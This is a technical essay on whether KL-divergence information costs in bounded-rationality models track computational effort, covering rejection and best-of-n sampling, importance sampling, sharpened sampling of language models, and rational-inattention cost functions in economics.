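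If a blind searcher must return one of the candidates it drew, it can't reach the same policy with fewer draws on average than the rejection sampler. When a search takes E[N] draws on average, action x turns up E[N] × Q(x) times on average, and the agent can't choose x more often than it turns up. So E[N] is at least P(x)/Q(x) for every action. The largest ratio in the example is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which is the average number of draws the rejection sampler takes. KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, and an average can't exceed the largest value, so exp(KL) is also a lower bound on the expected number of draws, equal to 1.73 in the example.

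The bound can be very loose. Suppose one action in a million is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and exp(α) is also a million. The agent then takes the good action half the time, and its divergence from a uniform prior is 6.2 nats. The exponential of that is about 500, but the agent needs about 500,000 draws. Half its choices require a very long search and the rest almost none, and averaging the logarithms of the search lengths gives the long searches much less weight than averaging the lengths themselves.

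The bound is much tighter when utilities vary smoothly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, and the number of policies the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to α. For large α, the sampler needs about 2α draws and the divergence is about ln(2α) − 1 nats, so the number of draws stays at about 2.7 times exp(KL) from a hundred draws to a hundred thousand. On problems like this one, a researcher could predict the search time quite well from the divergence, but only by taking its exponential.

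### Paying per draw and paying per nat

The free-energy formula penalizes divergence from the prior, measured in nats, while a blind searcher's effort is the number of draws it makes. In the four-action problem, these two quantities grow very differently as reliability increases.

| Probability of the good action | Expected draws | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the prior) | 1 | 0 |
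| 0.50 | 2 | 0.144 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.549 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.386 |

Each 25-point increase in reliability takes exactly one more draw, but going from 75 to 100 percent adds almost six times as many nats of divergence as going from 25 to 50 percent. This is why the agent penalized 0.455 per nat stops at 75 percent.

An agent that is penalized for each draw has no reason to stop searching partway. If its latest draw was a bad action, another draw has a one-in-four chance of finding the good one, which adds 0.25 to its expected reward. If the penalty per draw is less than 0.25, the agent keeps drawing until it succeeds and is always right. If the penalty is greater, the agent accepts its first draw and is right a quarter of the time. At exactly 0.25, it is indifferent. So in this task, a penalty on search time would not produce the graded errors that free energy predicts.

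An agent with a deadline can make choices much like those of the information-bounded agent. If it may draw up to five times and stops early when it finds the good action, it succeeds 76 percent of the time and makes 3.05 draws on average. This similarity supports the "as if" reading, but the agent doesn't weigh nats against utility. If someone offered it more time at a fixed price per draw, the free-energy formula would predict its response incorrectly.

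### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler blind search that engineers use to improve a language model's answers. They draw n answers from the model and keep the one that scores highest. Many papers give the divergence of the resulting policy from the original model as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value.

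| Samples | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 |

Going from ten samples to a million takes 100,000 times as much sampling and raises the bound about ninefold. The bound is close to the true divergence when the model has so many possible answers that it rarely draws the same one twice. When there are few possible answers, the bound can be far too high. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model gives one of two equally likely answers, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats) for any n. The limit in the four-action problem is 1.386 nats. A machine that keeps sampling after it has found the best answer uses more time without increasing its divergence.

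Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n answers beats a single ordinary answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 90 percent for nine answers and 99 percent for 99.

Suppose the utilities of an agent's possible answers follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that answers above any given level become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra point of utility. The best of n samples then has an expected utility of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and the nth sample adds 1/n. If each sample also reduces the agent's utility by 0.01, it should stop at about 100 samples. If each reduces it by 0.02, it should stop at about 50.

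For an agent penalized per nat, the benefit and the information cost both grow like ln n, where n is the number of samples. With a penalty of 1.1 per nat, the agent stops at six samples. With a penalty of 0.9, each further sample is worth more than its information cost, so the agent never stops. No penalty per nat reproduces the steady response of the agent penalized per sample. Treating nats as proportional to search time would therefore give badly wrong predictions of the per-sample agent's behavior, although both costs rise with every sample.

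These calculations assume that the agent can recognize a good answer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied best-of-n sampling when the score is an imperfect guide to quality. They measured computation by the number of answers the algorithm draws and evaluates. As n grows, the algorithm becomes more likely to draw a very good answer, but also more likely to draw a bad one that the scoring model overrates. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n increased, while the searches took longer and moved further from the original model.

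### When exp(KL) samples are enough

The best-known result linking divergence to a number of samples concerns importance sampling, which estimates an average under a distribution P by drawing samples from another distribution Q and weighting each by P/Q. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that, in fairly general conditions, an accurate estimate needs roughly exp(KL) samples and that far fewer are not enough. This supports an exponential link better than the search model alone does, because it gives matching upper and lower bounds and doesn't assume additivity.

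This estimate can be far off, however. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, each sample is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the goal is to estimate averages for a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time. The divergence is 13.1 nats, which corresponds to about 480,000 samples. But the theorem leaves a margin that depends on how much log(P/Q) varies between outcomes, and its standard deviation here is about 4.8 nats. One standard deviation in either direction gives 4,100 or 56 million samples. The result is still useful, since the older method, based on the variance, would require about 4.9 billion. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe the cutoff as sharp on a logarithmic scale, but the time spent sampling depends on the number of samples, not its logarithm.

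The result also depends on log(P/Q) staying close to its average. It does not stay close in the problem with one good action in a million, where it is about 13.1 for the good action and −0.7 for the others, and the policy takes each kind half the time. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found the exact condition for the estimate to converge in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. The ratio P/Q for an outcome drawn from the target distribution P must be much smaller than the number of samples, with a probability that approaches 1. Here the ratio is 500,000 half the time, so the method needs far more than 500,000 samples, although exp(KL) is only 500. Beh and colleagues also prove that the estimate converges, without further assumptions, if the logarithm of the number of samples grows much faster than the divergence, but the number of samples can then be a high power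 of exp(KL).

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from a family of divergences and finds that KL and χ² give sharper limits than the Hellinger distance. For blind search, χ² is often a better guide than KL. Huang and colleagues base their guarantee for best-of-n sampling on the average of P/Q under P, which equals the χ² divergence plus one. In the one-in-a-million problem, this average is about 250,000, or half the number of draws the agent needs.

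They also show that penalizing χ² divergence instead of KL can make the optimal policy much faster to sample. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 0.05 per unit of divergence, the optimal policy under χ² takes on the order of 20 draws to sample, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under KL with the same penalty, the ratio P/Q can reach exp(20), so rejection sampling may take up to 485 million draws. A policy that is optimal under a small KL penalty can therefore be extremely slow to carry out by blind search.

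### Search with structure

All these links assume that the searcher learns nothing from a failed draw. That assumption fails for the sorted list that Gottwald and Braun use as an example. Finding one item among 2^20 takes about 20 comparisons instead of about a million blind draws, but the information cost is 20 bits either way.

Sorting the list takes about 20 million comparisons, far more than a single blind search. Each search of the sorted list is about 50,000 times shorter than a blind one, so sorting reduces the total number of comparisons only after about 20 searches. A search for one item can therefore be short because an earlier process did some of the work, and the divergence of the present decision from the prior doesn't include that work.

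Many cases fall between these extremes. Imagine a lock with 20 switches, each either up or down, and only one setting that opens it. If the lock gives no other sign, a person who tries settings at random needs about a million attempts. Now suppose the switches form equal groups, and the lock clicks whenever the person sets a whole group correctly, so the person can work on one group at a time.

| Switches per group | Groups | Average random attempts | Information |
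|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| 10 | 2 | 2,048 | 20 bits |
| 5 | 4 | 128 | 20 bits |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 bits |

In the bottom row, information is proportional to search time because every switch clicks separately. Each bit takes two attempts on average, so a lock with twice as many switches takes twice as long. The same holds for any task that splits into steps of a fixed size, as long as the agent gets feedback after every step. Without that feedback, each extra bit doubles the time. The size of the divergence doesn't show whether an agent searches in this stepwise way, so a researcher needs separate evidence of that before treating information cost as proportional to time.

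### The cost of computing the bounded policy

The information-bounded policy can itself take a lot of work to compute. To get exact probabilities, the agent needs the normalizing constant Z, a sum over every available action. This sum is easy to compute for four actions, but a language model that writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible answers, too many to add up one by one.

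Rejection sampling avoids computing Z, but the agent needs to know the highest available utility or an upper limit on it. In the four-action problem, the highest utility is 1. An agent that sets the limit at 2 accepts the good action one time in nine and a bad one one time in 81. Its policy and its divergence from the prior (0.549 nats) stay the same, but it needs 27 draws on average instead of three. If it sets the limit too low, at 0.5, it needs fewer draws but takes the good action only half the time.

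An agent penalized for mutual information must also find its prior, which is how often it takes each action overall and so depends on the policy it is trying to find. The standard solution is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts with a guess at the overall frequencies, computes the best policy for that guess, works out the frequencies this policy would produce, and repeats with those frequencies.

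Suppose a person sees one of three equally common images. The left key is correct for two of them and the right key for the third. A correct press is worth 1, and exp(α) = 9. If the algorithm starts with equal frequencies, its successive estimates of the probability of pressing left are 0.5, 0.633, 0.680 and 0.697, and they approach 0.708. This limit is above two thirds because the best compressed policy favors the more common key. Each round updates every combination of image and key, which means six updates here but four million for a million states and four actions. Chess has too many positions for any computer to list.

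Drawing from the optimal policy can be hard even if the agent never has to write the policy down. In the earlier example of dividing 100 people into two teams, the information cost is low but the problem is NP-hard. Similarly, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) show in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that finding a language model's most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, although the model can quickly compute the probability of any given answer.

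### One distribution, reached by sampling or by training

Recent work on language models allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can reach similar behavior in two ways. Take the original model as the prior Q, and let the utility of an answer be ln Q(x), so that the agent prefers answers the model already considers likely. As Huang and colleagues note in the same paper, the policy that maximizes utility minus a KL cost is then the original distribution raised to a power:

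P(x) ∝ Q(x)^(1+α)

With α = 3, each answer's probability is proportional to the fourth power of its original probability. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used this power in experiments on mathematics and science questions and tried to sample from the resulting distribution without training.

Sharpening each token's probabilities separately takes almost no extra time, but it gives a different distribution from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose a model starts its answer with "a" 40 percent of the time and then always continues in the same way. Otherwise it starts with "b" and continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 20 percent. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives "a" a weight of 0.16 and the three "b" answers a combined weight of 0.12, so 57 percent of answers start with "a". Squaring the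 probabilities of the first tokens gives weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so only 31 percent do. To choose the first token with the right probability, a sampler has to take account of everything that might follow it.

Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random position in it, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps either the new version or the old one. The rule for deciding uses only the ratio of the two versions' weights, so the normalizing constant cancels out. If the program repeats this enough times, its answers follow the target distribution, but the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. With ten rewrites per block of text, the method generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

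On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.6 percent correctly with ordinary sampling and 74.8 percent with this method. After reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, it scored 78.5 percent. On programming problems, the sampling method scored higher than the trained model, at 57.3 percent against 53.7 percent. Extra sampling can therefore replace much of the training. However, the two methods don't produce exactly the same distribution, since the trained model's answers were more concentrated among those to which the original model gave the highest probability. The results therefore don't show how much computation each method would need to produce the same policy.

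One of the training methods that Huang and colleagues analyze theoretically has the power distribution as its exact optimum. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would have the same divergence from the original model as a perfect sampler, but it would produce each answer at the ordinary speed. If training used as many tokens as a million ordinary answers, then after about 128,000 questions the trained model would have used fewer tokens in total than a sampler that needs 8.84 times as many tokens per answer. The trained model would also be easier to search, because once a model gives its best answer a probability above one half, a program can find that answer by taking the most likely token at every step.

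Training doesn't avoid the search altogether. Huang and colleagues study methods that can only draw answers from the original model and look up their probabilities. They prove that, in the worst case, any such method needs a number of samples at least proportional to the average of 1/Q(x\*), where x\* is the best answer to each question. For a single question, 1/Q(x\*) is the exponential of the divergence between always giving the best answer and the original model, so blind search again takes exponentially many samples. Across several questions, the exponential of the average divergence can understate the average of 1/Q(x\*). If the best answer has a probability of one in ten for one question and one in a thousand for another, the average divergence is 4.6 nats, whose exponential is 100, but the average of 1/Q(x\*) is 505. Huang and colleagues also show that a method that explores deliberately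 can need fewer samples if the set of possible models has enough structure.

Using the structure of reasoning also speeds up sampling from a fixed target distribution. A reasoning model makes a few important decisions, such as which proof method to use, and most of its text follows from them. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) changed Karan and Du's method so that it rewrites from points where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, which tend to be the decision points. This change doesn't affect the target distribution or its divergence from the original model. In a simplified model of reasoning as a path through a tree, they proved that the number of rewrites needed grows at most in proportion to the number of decisions. When rewrites start at random positions, the number grows at least in proportion to the length of the text divided by the position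 of the first decision. Ignoring constant factors, a 3,000-token answer with eight decisions, the first at token 10, would need about 8 rewrites instead of 300.

In their experiments, the new method raised the score of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on MATH500 from 67.4 to 71.9 percent with the same number of rewrites. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also concentrates the rewriting where the model is uncertain, and reports that the computation required then depends on the total uncertainty in an answer instead of its length. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs a loosely sharpened sampler beside a strongly sharpened one and swaps answers between them, so that the strongly sharpened one doesn't get stuck on one line of reasoning.

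None of these programs runs long enough to guarantee that it has reached the target, and the benefit doesn't always appear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school math contest. The method scored 10 percent on 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the same as ordinary sampling, and the share of responses without a final answer on AIME problems rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. The failure could mean that likely answers are not good answers for this model, or that ten rewrites per block left the program far from its target. Knowing the target's divergence from the original model wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the divergence doesn't determine how many rewrites the program needs to reach the target.

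## How much depends on the choice of prior

In best-of-n sampling, the prior is the model the engineer samples answers from, so anyone can look it up. Nobody has a record of a shopper's or chess player's starting distribution, so a researcher has to choose one, and the information cost depends heavily on that choice.

The table shows how far the policy that chooses the right action 75 percent of the time in the four-action problem diverges from each of four priors. Each prior divides the probability it does not give to the right action equally among the bad actions.

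| Prior probability of the good action | KL divergence of the policy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.549 |
| 0.01 | 2.89 |
| 0 | Infinite |

A policy that equals the prior has zero information cost, even if the agent needed years of calculation to arrive at that policy. The information cost in the last row is infinite because the policy takes an action to which the prior assigns zero probability.

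The rows could also describe four different blind searchers. If 75 percent of a searcher's draws turn up the good action, it needs one draw to carry out the policy. If only 1 percent do, it needs at least 75 draws on average. So divergence can rise with search effort when Q is the distribution the agent draws from, but it has no such link when the researcher picks Q for simplicity or because it fits the data.

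If two priors never differ by more than a factor of two in the probability they assign to any action, the information costs computed from them differ by at most log 2 (0.69 nats). That difference is small for a policy whose information cost is hundreds of nats, but it is larger than the 0.549 nats in the example, and it can add up over a long series of decisions.

### Listing the same option twice

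A researcher who knows nothing about an agent's habits will often use a uniform prior. The prediction then depends on how the researcher lists the options. Suppose one of the three bad actions is pressing a red button, and the researcher lists pressing it with the left hand and pressing it with the right hand as separate actions. There are now five actions, each with a prior probability of 0.2. With exp(α) = 9, the predicted probability of the good action falls from 0.75 to 9/13, or 0.69. If the researcher splits the good action in two instead, its predicted probability rises to 0.86. If the researcher splits a bad action into a thousand versions, the predicted probability of the good action falls below 1 percent.

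The agent's situation is the same in all these cases. Ortega and colleagues' search model avoids the problem by dividing the prior probability of "take the train" among the seats. That works if the researcher chose a prior before listing the options, but a uniform prior is determined by that list.

The problem predates information costs. According to Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, the economist Gérard Debreu raised it in 1960 as an objection to the psychologist Duncan Luce's theory of choice. In Luce's theory, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available, so adding a copy of one option lowers the probability of choosing each of the others.

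Roboticists often use the exponential choice rule with a uniform prior to predict how people move, and call it the Boltzmann model. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested how well it handles duplicate options in an online study. One group of people chose a route around an obstacle on a grid, with one short route on each side, equal in length, and 47.5 percent went left. Another group had two more routes of the same length on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 percent of this group would go left, while a model that treats the three routes on the right as a single option predicted 47.5 percent. Of the 37 people in the group, 15 (41 percent) went left, which is significantly different from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the other one. With so few people, the study can't rule out a small effect of the extra routes.

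Bobu and colleagues' correction divides each route's weight by its total similarity to all available routes. This amounts to a nonuniform prior that gives less probability to routes that closely resemble many others. The researcher must decide which features make two routes similar and how quickly similarity falls as those features diverge. If people notice another feature that makes every route look different, their behavior approaches the Boltzmann prediction again.

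The choice of prior also affects what an observer infers about a person's preferences. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm to show how it should carry a mug past a laptop. The robot interpreted each movement by comparing it with a random sample of alternatives. The correction made the robot's conclusions vary less from sample to sample when it learned from one person at a time using small samples, but more when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

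The arm's possible movements form a continuum, so a uniform prior is defined only once the researcher chooses a scale. Suppose a driver covers 60 kilometers at a constant speed between 30 and 60 kilometers per hour, which takes between one and two hours. A prior that is uniform over speed gives a probability of 1/3 to driving slower than 40 kilometers per hour. A prior that is uniform over travel time gives a probability of 1/2, because driving slower than 40 means taking more than an hour and a half. If a trip slower than 40 is worth 1, a faster one is worth 0, and exp(α) = 9, the model predicts a slow trip 82 percent of the time with the first prior and 90 percent with the second.

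KL divergence is the same on any scale, provided the researcher converts the policy and the prior together. Entropy changes with the scale, so measuring a position in centimeters instead of meters raises its entropy by log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Sims pointed out that mutual information needs no outside reference distribution, and many researchers see it as the solution to the problem of choosing a prior.

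### The agent's average behavior as the prior

The standard answer is to have the theory derive the prior from the agent's own behavior, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one. Mutual information does this by measuring divergence from the agent's overall action frequencies, which *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* (Csaba, 2021) calls the "barycenter".

Matějka and McKay show that an agent with this prior ignores a duplicate if it knows beforehand that the two options have the same value. In one of their examples, a traveler chooses between a train and one or more buses. Suppose the train is always worth 0.5, while a bus is equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0. Let exp(α) = 9, and suppose a red and a blue bus always have the same speed.

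| Options and prior | Takes a bus when buses are fast | Takes a bus when buses are slow |
|---|---|---|
| Train and one bus, uniform prior | 75% | 25% |
| Train and two buses, uniform prior | 86% | 40% |
| Train and two buses, optimal prior | 75% | 25% |

The optimal prior gives the train a probability of one half and can divide the other half between the buses in any proportion. This prior answers Debreu's objection for an agent who knows that the buses are equivalent.

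The traveler's choice depends on what other situations they might have faced. If the speeds of the two buses are independent rather than matched, the second bus is a useful alternative when the first is slow, and the train's share of the optimal prior falls from 50 to 13 percent. On a day when both buses are fast, a traveler used to matched buses takes the train 25 percent of the time and one used to independent buses takes it 5 percent of the time, although their options that day are identical.

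Matějka and McKay show that the optimal prior maximizes the average of (1/α) log Z, the free energy the agent achieves in each task, over the distribution of tasks. An analyst therefore needs the whole distribution to find the optimal prior, and there is no general formula for this prior. A psychologist who shows images in fixed proportions knows the distribution, but a researcher watching commuters doesn't, and neither does a commuter who has just moved to a new city.

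The information cost also leaves out the work of learning the prior, which can be small in nats but large in computation. Suppose an agent has four actions and a settled policy but doesn't know how often it takes each action overall, so it estimates these frequencies from its past choices. Over a thousand decisions, its total divergence from the estimates is only about 10 nats more than its divergence from the true frequencies, or 0.01 per decision. But an agent without a settled policy has to find the policy and the prior together, for example with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which is slow when there are many states.

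### A charge that shrinks with confidence

Mutual information also depends on the agent's initial beliefs about the state of the world. Suppose a geological test reports whether there is oil under a field and is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the oil is there. The mutual information between the presence of oil and the report is lower if the agent is already more confident about whether there is oil before the test.

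| Initial belief that there is oil | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.368 |
| 90% | 0.146 |
| 99% | 0.017 |
| 100% | 0 |

The test uses the same equipment and takes the same time in every row, and a laboratory wouldn't charge less because its customer was already nearly sure of the answer. Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022), in *Experimental Cost of Information*, prove that a cost that depends only on the experiment can't produce this pattern. An experiment here is anything that yields each possible result with a known probability in each state, which includes reading a contract or hiring a consultant. Such a cost is the same whatever the agent believes, so if it approaches zero as the agent approaches certainty, it must be zero everywhere. The proof covers entropy and every other bounded measure of uncertainty that economists use in the same way.

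This counts against treating information cost as proportional to computational cost more directly than the comparison of copying with scrambling, which were different programs with the same information cost. Here one procedure, running for the same time on the same machine, has many information costs, depending on what its user believes. Mutual information can still serve as a lower bound on the length of the report, which is one bit (0.693 nats), since no row exceeds that.

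The two approaches may differ very little when a single person makes a decision with fixed beliefs, but they differ sharply in games, where a player's beliefs concern what another player will do. Denti and colleagues show this with a simplified version of economist Doron Ravid's bargaining game. A seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer for a good that both sides know is worth, say, $100 to the buyer. The price is in a long contract that takes the buyer effort to study.

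Suppose the cost of studying a contract is measured by mutual information, and the buyer is certain that the seller will ask $40. Every way of studying the contract then has zero information cost, because the buyer has no uncertainty to reduce. The buyer can check the price exactly, accept at $40, and refuse anything else. A seller who asks for more sells nothing, so the seller asks $40 and the buyer's belief is correct. The same reasoning works for $10 or $100, so the theory allows every price up to the full value of the good.

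Ravid removed most of these outcomes by requiring the buyer's strategy to remain sensible when the seller might, with tiny probability, ask any price. If a nat costs $20, then in the remaining outcome with trade, the seller asks $100 and the buyer accepts 80 percent of the time.

Denti and colleagues instead assign every informative experiment a positive cost that doesn't depend on beliefs. A buyer who was sure to accept wouldn't waste money studying the contract. The seller could then ask for more than $100 without the buyer noticing, and a buyer who expected this would refuse. So trade must sometimes fail. By similar reasoning, if any trade takes place, the buyer gains from it on average, and the seller sometimes asks for less than $100 and sometimes more. These results hold for any such costs and need no extra rule to remove unwanted outcomes.

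To give each test an information cost that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, Denti and colleagues calculate mutual information from a fixed reference belief, such as a uniform one. This keeps a version of the exponential choice rule, but it also brings back the problem of duplicates. If the two states are "oil" and "no oil", a test has an information cost of 0.368 nats under a uniform reference belief. If the researcher divides "oil" into "shallow oil" and "deep oil", the uniform belief gives oil a probability of 2/3, and the information cost of the same test falls to 0.332 nats.

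Achim and Ozbek (2025), in *Flexible Learning via Noise Reduction*, call the vanishing cost the "free at full information" property. In their alternative, the agent chooses how much noise to leave in a measurement, and the cost depends on that noise. They apply this to a market where a buyer learns about a product's quality, and find a single equilibrium.

### Gathering evidence in steps

Defenders of entropy costs can reply that people usually gather evidence a little at a time, rather than from one fixed test, and stop when they are sure enough. Someone who starts out confident can stop sooner, so their average cost of learning should be lower.

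An example from Denti and colleagues shows that this is partly right. Applied to the oil field, the example has a free test that detects oil half the time when oil is present and never reports oil when there is none. A second test costs 1 and always gives the right answer. An agent that runs the free test first needs the paid one only if the free test finds nothing, so its average payment is 1 − π/2, where π is its initial belief that there is oil. The payment is 0.75 at a belief of 50 percent and 0.55 at 90 percent. But as the agent approaches certainty that there is oil, the payment approaches 0.5, whereas an entropy cost would approach zero.

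Denti and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two states, under some technical conditions. However many steps the agent takes, the total cost can't approach zero as the prior approaches certainty unless it is zero everywhere. Their main condition is that the cost of each step depends only on the experiment the agent runs in that step, not on the agent's beliefs at that point.

Several economists have derived entropy costs from step-by-step learning by dropping this condition. For example, Alexander Bloedel and Weijie Zhong set the cost of each step equal to the uncertainty it removes, so the costs of the steps add up exactly to the entropy cost of the whole process. Denti and colleagues find this close to circular, because it explains why the total cost depends on initial beliefs by assuming that the cost of each step depends on current beliefs.

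Their condition suits a processor that takes the same time to evaluate each sample, whatever it has already found. It might not suit a mind that works faster as it rules out possibilities, but a defender would have to show that with evidence about how the mind works, not with an entropy formula.

When the agent simply pays for time, a different measure appears. Stephen Morris and Philipp Strack studied an agent that watches a noisy signal drift up in one state and down in the other, and pays a fixed amount per second. Its average cost is proportional to

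(1 − π) D(P₀‖P₁) + π D(P₁‖P₀)

where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of the agent's final conclusions in the two states. If those conclusions are right 90 percent of the time in either state, the expression equals 1.76 nats at every belief, while mutual information falls from 0.368 nats to zero. So there is a machine whose average running time is proportional to a KL divergence. But the divergence is between the conclusions the agent reaches in one state and those it reaches in the other, and no prior over actions enters into it.

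### States that are hard to tell apart

As the earlier task of judging 100 colored balls showed, mutual information also does not depend on how similar two states are. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) uses a similar screen to show how this affects predicted choices. The number of red balls is equally likely to be 40, 49, 51 or 60, and the rest are blue. A person can accept a bet that wins a set amount if most of the balls are blue and loses the same amount if most are red, or can decline it and neither win nor lose anything.

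An agent whose information cost is measured by mutual information accepts equally often whether there are 40 red balls or 49. This follows from the additivity that singles out Shannon's measure. Uncertainty about the number of red balls equals uncertainty about the majority color plus the average uncertainty about the number once that color is known. Only the majority color affects the payoff, so an agent that behaved differently at 40 and 49 would incur a cost for information it couldn't use.

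In experiments by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh, which Walker-Jones cites, people accepted less often as the number of red balls rose. Almost any real method of looking should produce this pattern. If a person glances at balls at random, telling 49 from 51 takes about 100 times as many glances as telling 40 from 60 with the same reliability.

The additivity that makes KL divergence unique in Gottwald and Braun's theory therefore leads to a wrong prediction here. Other measures of uncertainty may avoid this error but still fail elsewhere. In *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, Denti (2022) assumes that the cost of learning is the expected reduction in some measure of uncertainty, and derives conditions that people's choices must then meet, whichever measure is used. He also identifies experimental situations in which that assumption isn't compelling.

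### Costs built from other inputs

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *The Cost of Information*, start from the work of producing evidence. They require that equally informative experiments cost the same, that the cost of two independent experiments be the sum of their separate costs, and that an experiment with a 50 percent chance of yielding nothing cost half as much as one that always works. With a continuity condition, these requirements lead to the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

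C = Σ βᵢⱼ D(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ), over all ordered pairs of states i and j

Here Pᵢ gives the probability of each result in state i, and βᵢⱼ measures how hard it is to rule out state j when the true state is i. The formula contains no prior over states or actions. A company that telephones 200 customers pays twice as much as one that telephones 100, but mutual information less than doubles because later answers partly repeat earlier ones. For example, running the oil test twice at a belief of 50 percent doubles the work but raises mutual information from 0.368 to only 0.514 nats.

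The researcher has to supply the coefficients. For states that lie along a line, such as temperatures, Pomatto and colleagues add two further assumptions and obtain βᵢⱼ = κ/(i − j)², where κ is a constant. The coefficient for 49 and 51 red balls is then 100 times the coefficient for 40 and 60. A glance at a random ball provides about 100 times as much evidence for telling 40 from 60 as for telling 49 from 51, so each glance adds nearly the same information cost for either pair. For an agent that learns by glancing, this cost is almost exactly proportional to the number of glances.

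The formula fits exact calculation badly. It gives an infinite cost to any result that rules out a state with certainty, so Pomatto and colleagues exclude such results. But a computer can read a stored bit, or try every possible factor of a small number, and determine the answer with certainty in finite time.

Pomatto and colleagues think their cost and Sims's apply to different activities, so they don't regard theirs as a correction of his. Their cost applies to producing information, as a newspaper's reporters do when they investigate a story, while Sims's applies to processing it, as readers do when they take the story in. Denti and colleagues think that costs on experiments can represent both activities. For example, the experiment can be an oil test or a careful reading of the test report. Neither account covers the calculations a chess player makes.

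With Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford's neighborhood-based costs, the researcher instead groups similar states into neighborhoods and sets a separate cost for telling apart the states within each one. This can make 49 and 51 red balls hard to distinguish. But if the cost within each neighborhood is a reduction in entropy, the total still vanishes as the agent becomes certain, so the oil test again has almost no information cost for a confident agent. Csaba notes that ignoring similarity is sometimes an advantage, since some large games have efficient equilibria only if information costs ignore it.

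A broader proposal keeps the idea of an optimal prior and changes the divergence. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, define the f-information of an experiment as

I = min Σ R(s) f( P₁(s)/R(s), …, Pₙ(s)/R(s) ), over all reference distributions R

where s is a result, P₁ to Pₙ are its distributions in the n states, and f is a convex function that equals zero when all the ratios are 1. One choice of f gives mutual information, and the best R is then the average frequency of each result. For other choices, the best R is generally something else. In a related measure that Csaba studies, suppose an action has a probability of 0.9 in one state and 0.3 in another, equally likely state. Its average frequency is 0.60, but with one setting of the measure its best reference probability is 0.57. So taking average behavior as the prior is a consequence of choosing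 KL divergence, and someone who doubts that choice has no independent reason to accept the prior.

f-information replaces the exponential in the choice rule with another function that depends on f. Bloedel and colleagues point out that people in perceptual experiments often respond less to rewards than mutual information predicts. A suitable f can account for this. They also construct a version, nested Shannon entropy, in which the agent first learns which group of similar states it is in and then about the states within that group. The researcher has to choose f, or the groups, and can often do so only by looking at behavior.

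All these proposals concern what the agent learns, but KL divergence also ignores how similar two actions are. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* therefore measures changes in the agent's policy with the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. The paper examines a game in which four players each receive 40 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. Each token in the pool returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. Over 20 rounds, the players mostly changed their contributions by fewer than five tokens at a time. Suppose a player's prior is to contribute exactly 20 tokens. A policy of contributing 21 and a policy of contributing nothing both have infinite KL divergence from that prior, but their Wasserstein distances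 from it are 1 and 20.

This measure needs a distance between actions, which is easy to define for tokens but not for chess moves. It also no longer yields the exponential choice rule. When cost is proportional to distance, the agent compares the gain from replacing each action in its prior with a better one against the cost of the distance between them, and switches completely if the gain is larger. Suppose every action in the four-action problem is at distance 1 from every other. The agent always takes the good action if a unit of distance costs less than 1, and keeps its prior if it costs more. It can end up at 75 percent reliability only if the cost is exactly 1, when it is indifferent between switching and not switching.

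## Can the model fit nearly any behavior?

An information-bounded agent chooses according to the rule P(x) ∝ Q(x) exp(αU(x)), where Q is the prior, U gives the utilities and α is the inverse temperature. A researcher sees only the agent's choices. Critics say that a researcher who picks the prior and the utilities after seeing those choices can explain any behavior. In its simple form, this criticism is correct, and the proof takes only a few lines.

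### Explaining a policy after the fact

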